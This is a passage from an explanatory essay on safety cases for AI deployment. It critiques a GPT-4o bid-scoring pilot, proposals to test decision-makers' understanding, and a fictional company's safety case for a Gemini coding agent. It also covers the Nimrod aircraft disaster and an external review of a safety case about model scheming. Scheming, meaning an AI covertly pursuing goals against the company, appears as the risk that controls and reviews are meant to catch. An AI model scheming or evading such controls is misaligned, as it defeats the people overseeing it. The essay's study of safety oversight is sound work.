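Their worked case uses the second pattern. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract, and in a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. There is no correct score to check against. The developers did not train the system on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the two-person teams were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the teams of one person and the model were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is at least as consistent as the old one.

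The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A difference of 0.2 percentage points on 200 tenders is less than half a tender. Lee and colleagues compare their 5% limit with the 2.8% rather than with the difference between the two processes, so a mixed team that was inconsistent 4.9% of the time would pass despite doing clearly worse than two people. Consistency alone also does not establish the main claim, that the process is as safe, fair and reliable as before, because two reviewers can agree perfectly on an unfair score.

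The format helps readers find these weaknesses quickly because it sets out the claim, the figures and the limit separately, although using it did not prevent the weaknesses.

### Assessing what the decision-maker understands

A clinic's director could approve a safety case without understanding it, especially if a language model wrote much of the text. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose assessing the understanding of the person who makes the decision. That person has to understand four things:

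- the safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence
- the system in its context, including the people and software around it
- the decision, including what happens if it is wrong
- the choice of that decision over the alternatives, such as hiring another nurse.

For each of the four, the decision-maker should be able to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. The director should be able to trace how the 3,000 answers support the claim and explain this in her own words. She should be able to predict what would happen to the argument if patients began sending photographs. She should also be able to raise plausible objections to the argument and work out how the case would have to change to meet them. Suggested tests include defending the case without help from an AI system and finding the flaw in a convincing but faulty AI-written text.

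Nobody can master every part of a large safety case, so the decision-maker may rely on an expert if she records why that trust is justified. She also keeps a register of what she does not understand. For each entry, she notes how well she understands the point and whether her decision depends on it. If it does, she has to resolve the gap, justify relying on someone else, or not go ahead.

The main trial concerned RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. A team of four spent 12 weeks role-playing as expert and decision-maker. They focused on scheming, which they defined as an AI system intentionally and covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the company's intentions.

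The team first tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for the model, but it did not fit. Google DeepMind had assumed its own internal oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. The case also covered only severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million or a single death. The team therefore narrowed the use to writing product code and added controls, such as physical limits on the robots that no software can override. They also limited RobotCorp's decision to whether to pay for more controls and evidence, and left the decision about deployment for later.

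The team claimed that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000 and divided that figure among the causes. It assigned 1 in 20,000 to human malice and 1 in 40,000 each to scheming and honest mistakes. The shares add up, but the team listed as an open doubt that nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000 figure. Most of the evidence for the new controls is marked "to be gathered".

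The trial used an invented company, so it cannot show whether the method leads to safer decisions. The team wrote tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them. Writing them did force team members to admit gaps in their own understanding of a case they had helped to build. Even a director who passed every test would understand only the argument about the model, and she could do that without anyone knowing why the model answers as it does.

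### The Nimrod safety case

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that people write them to confirm a conclusion they have already reached. The engineer Nancy Leveson is their best-known critic, and her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* examines how regulators use them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she has identified. An author who presumes that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. Hobbs reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

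On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, probably after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official inquiry quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

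Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems, which did most of the early work, left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The fatal fire hazard was among them. The company did not tell its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how many hazards it had left in this state. A ministry team later classified the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

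Trusting the Nimrod because of those 30 years of flying meant assuming that future flights would resemble past ones, although the aircraft were ageing and the air force was using them more heavily. The clinic's argument from its 3,000 answers relies on the same kind of assumption. But the Nimrod engineers had an advantage that the clinic lacks, because anyone who looked properly could understand what happens when fuel meets a hot pipe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss, but an equally careful team might still miss a hazard in a neural network.

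One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail, or whether another method would have done better. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection but reject some others, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They point out that one could ask of any safety activity whether it works and is worth its cost.

### Challenge, counter-arguments and untested uses

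In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He had recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would ask why a system might be dangerous. He had also recommended giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave*, a 2014 presentation by the MAA, Britain's military aviation regulator.

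Independent challenge is a common remedy. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers divided the argument between two people, who then criticised each other's work. They found that the main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, was broader than the evidence, because Google DeepMind's argument covered only scheming in one internal setting. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments that cover the other ways a model could cause harm.

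But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser as well. A standard would need to specify what the challenger does, for example reading the evidence, running their own tests and publishing their objections. This takes time, since safety cases can run to several hundred pages and people still review them mostly by hand.

Authors can also write counter-arguments into the case themselves, a practice that *Defeater Cards* (2026) aims to make more systematic. Authors may be tempted to choose objections they can easily answer, so Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether anyone has left out awkward facts or played down an expert's dissent, and whether the argument holds only because the system's boundary has been drawn too narrowly.

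Bisconti and Galisai would go further and make providers publish a list of untested functions and interactions, with a schedule for testing them. The clinic's list might include conversations of more than one question. A named doctor would have to test 500 of them by March, and until then the assistant would accept only one question from each patient. An assessor can check that the entry has an owner, a deadline and a temporary restriction, and return in March to see whether the doctor has run the tests, but the list will omit any gaps that nobody has thought of.

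A recorded gap can also remain dangerous. BAE Systems had marked the Nimrod's fire hazard as open, and the ministry team responsible for it then made the wrong decision. The clinic's doctor could make a similar mistake if she crossed the item off because 500 conversations produced no unsafe answers. That result would support only a failure rate below 1 in 167 for such conversations, which is not enough to support the clinic's claim of 1 in 1,000. She also still wouldn't know what kind of conversation might make the model fail.
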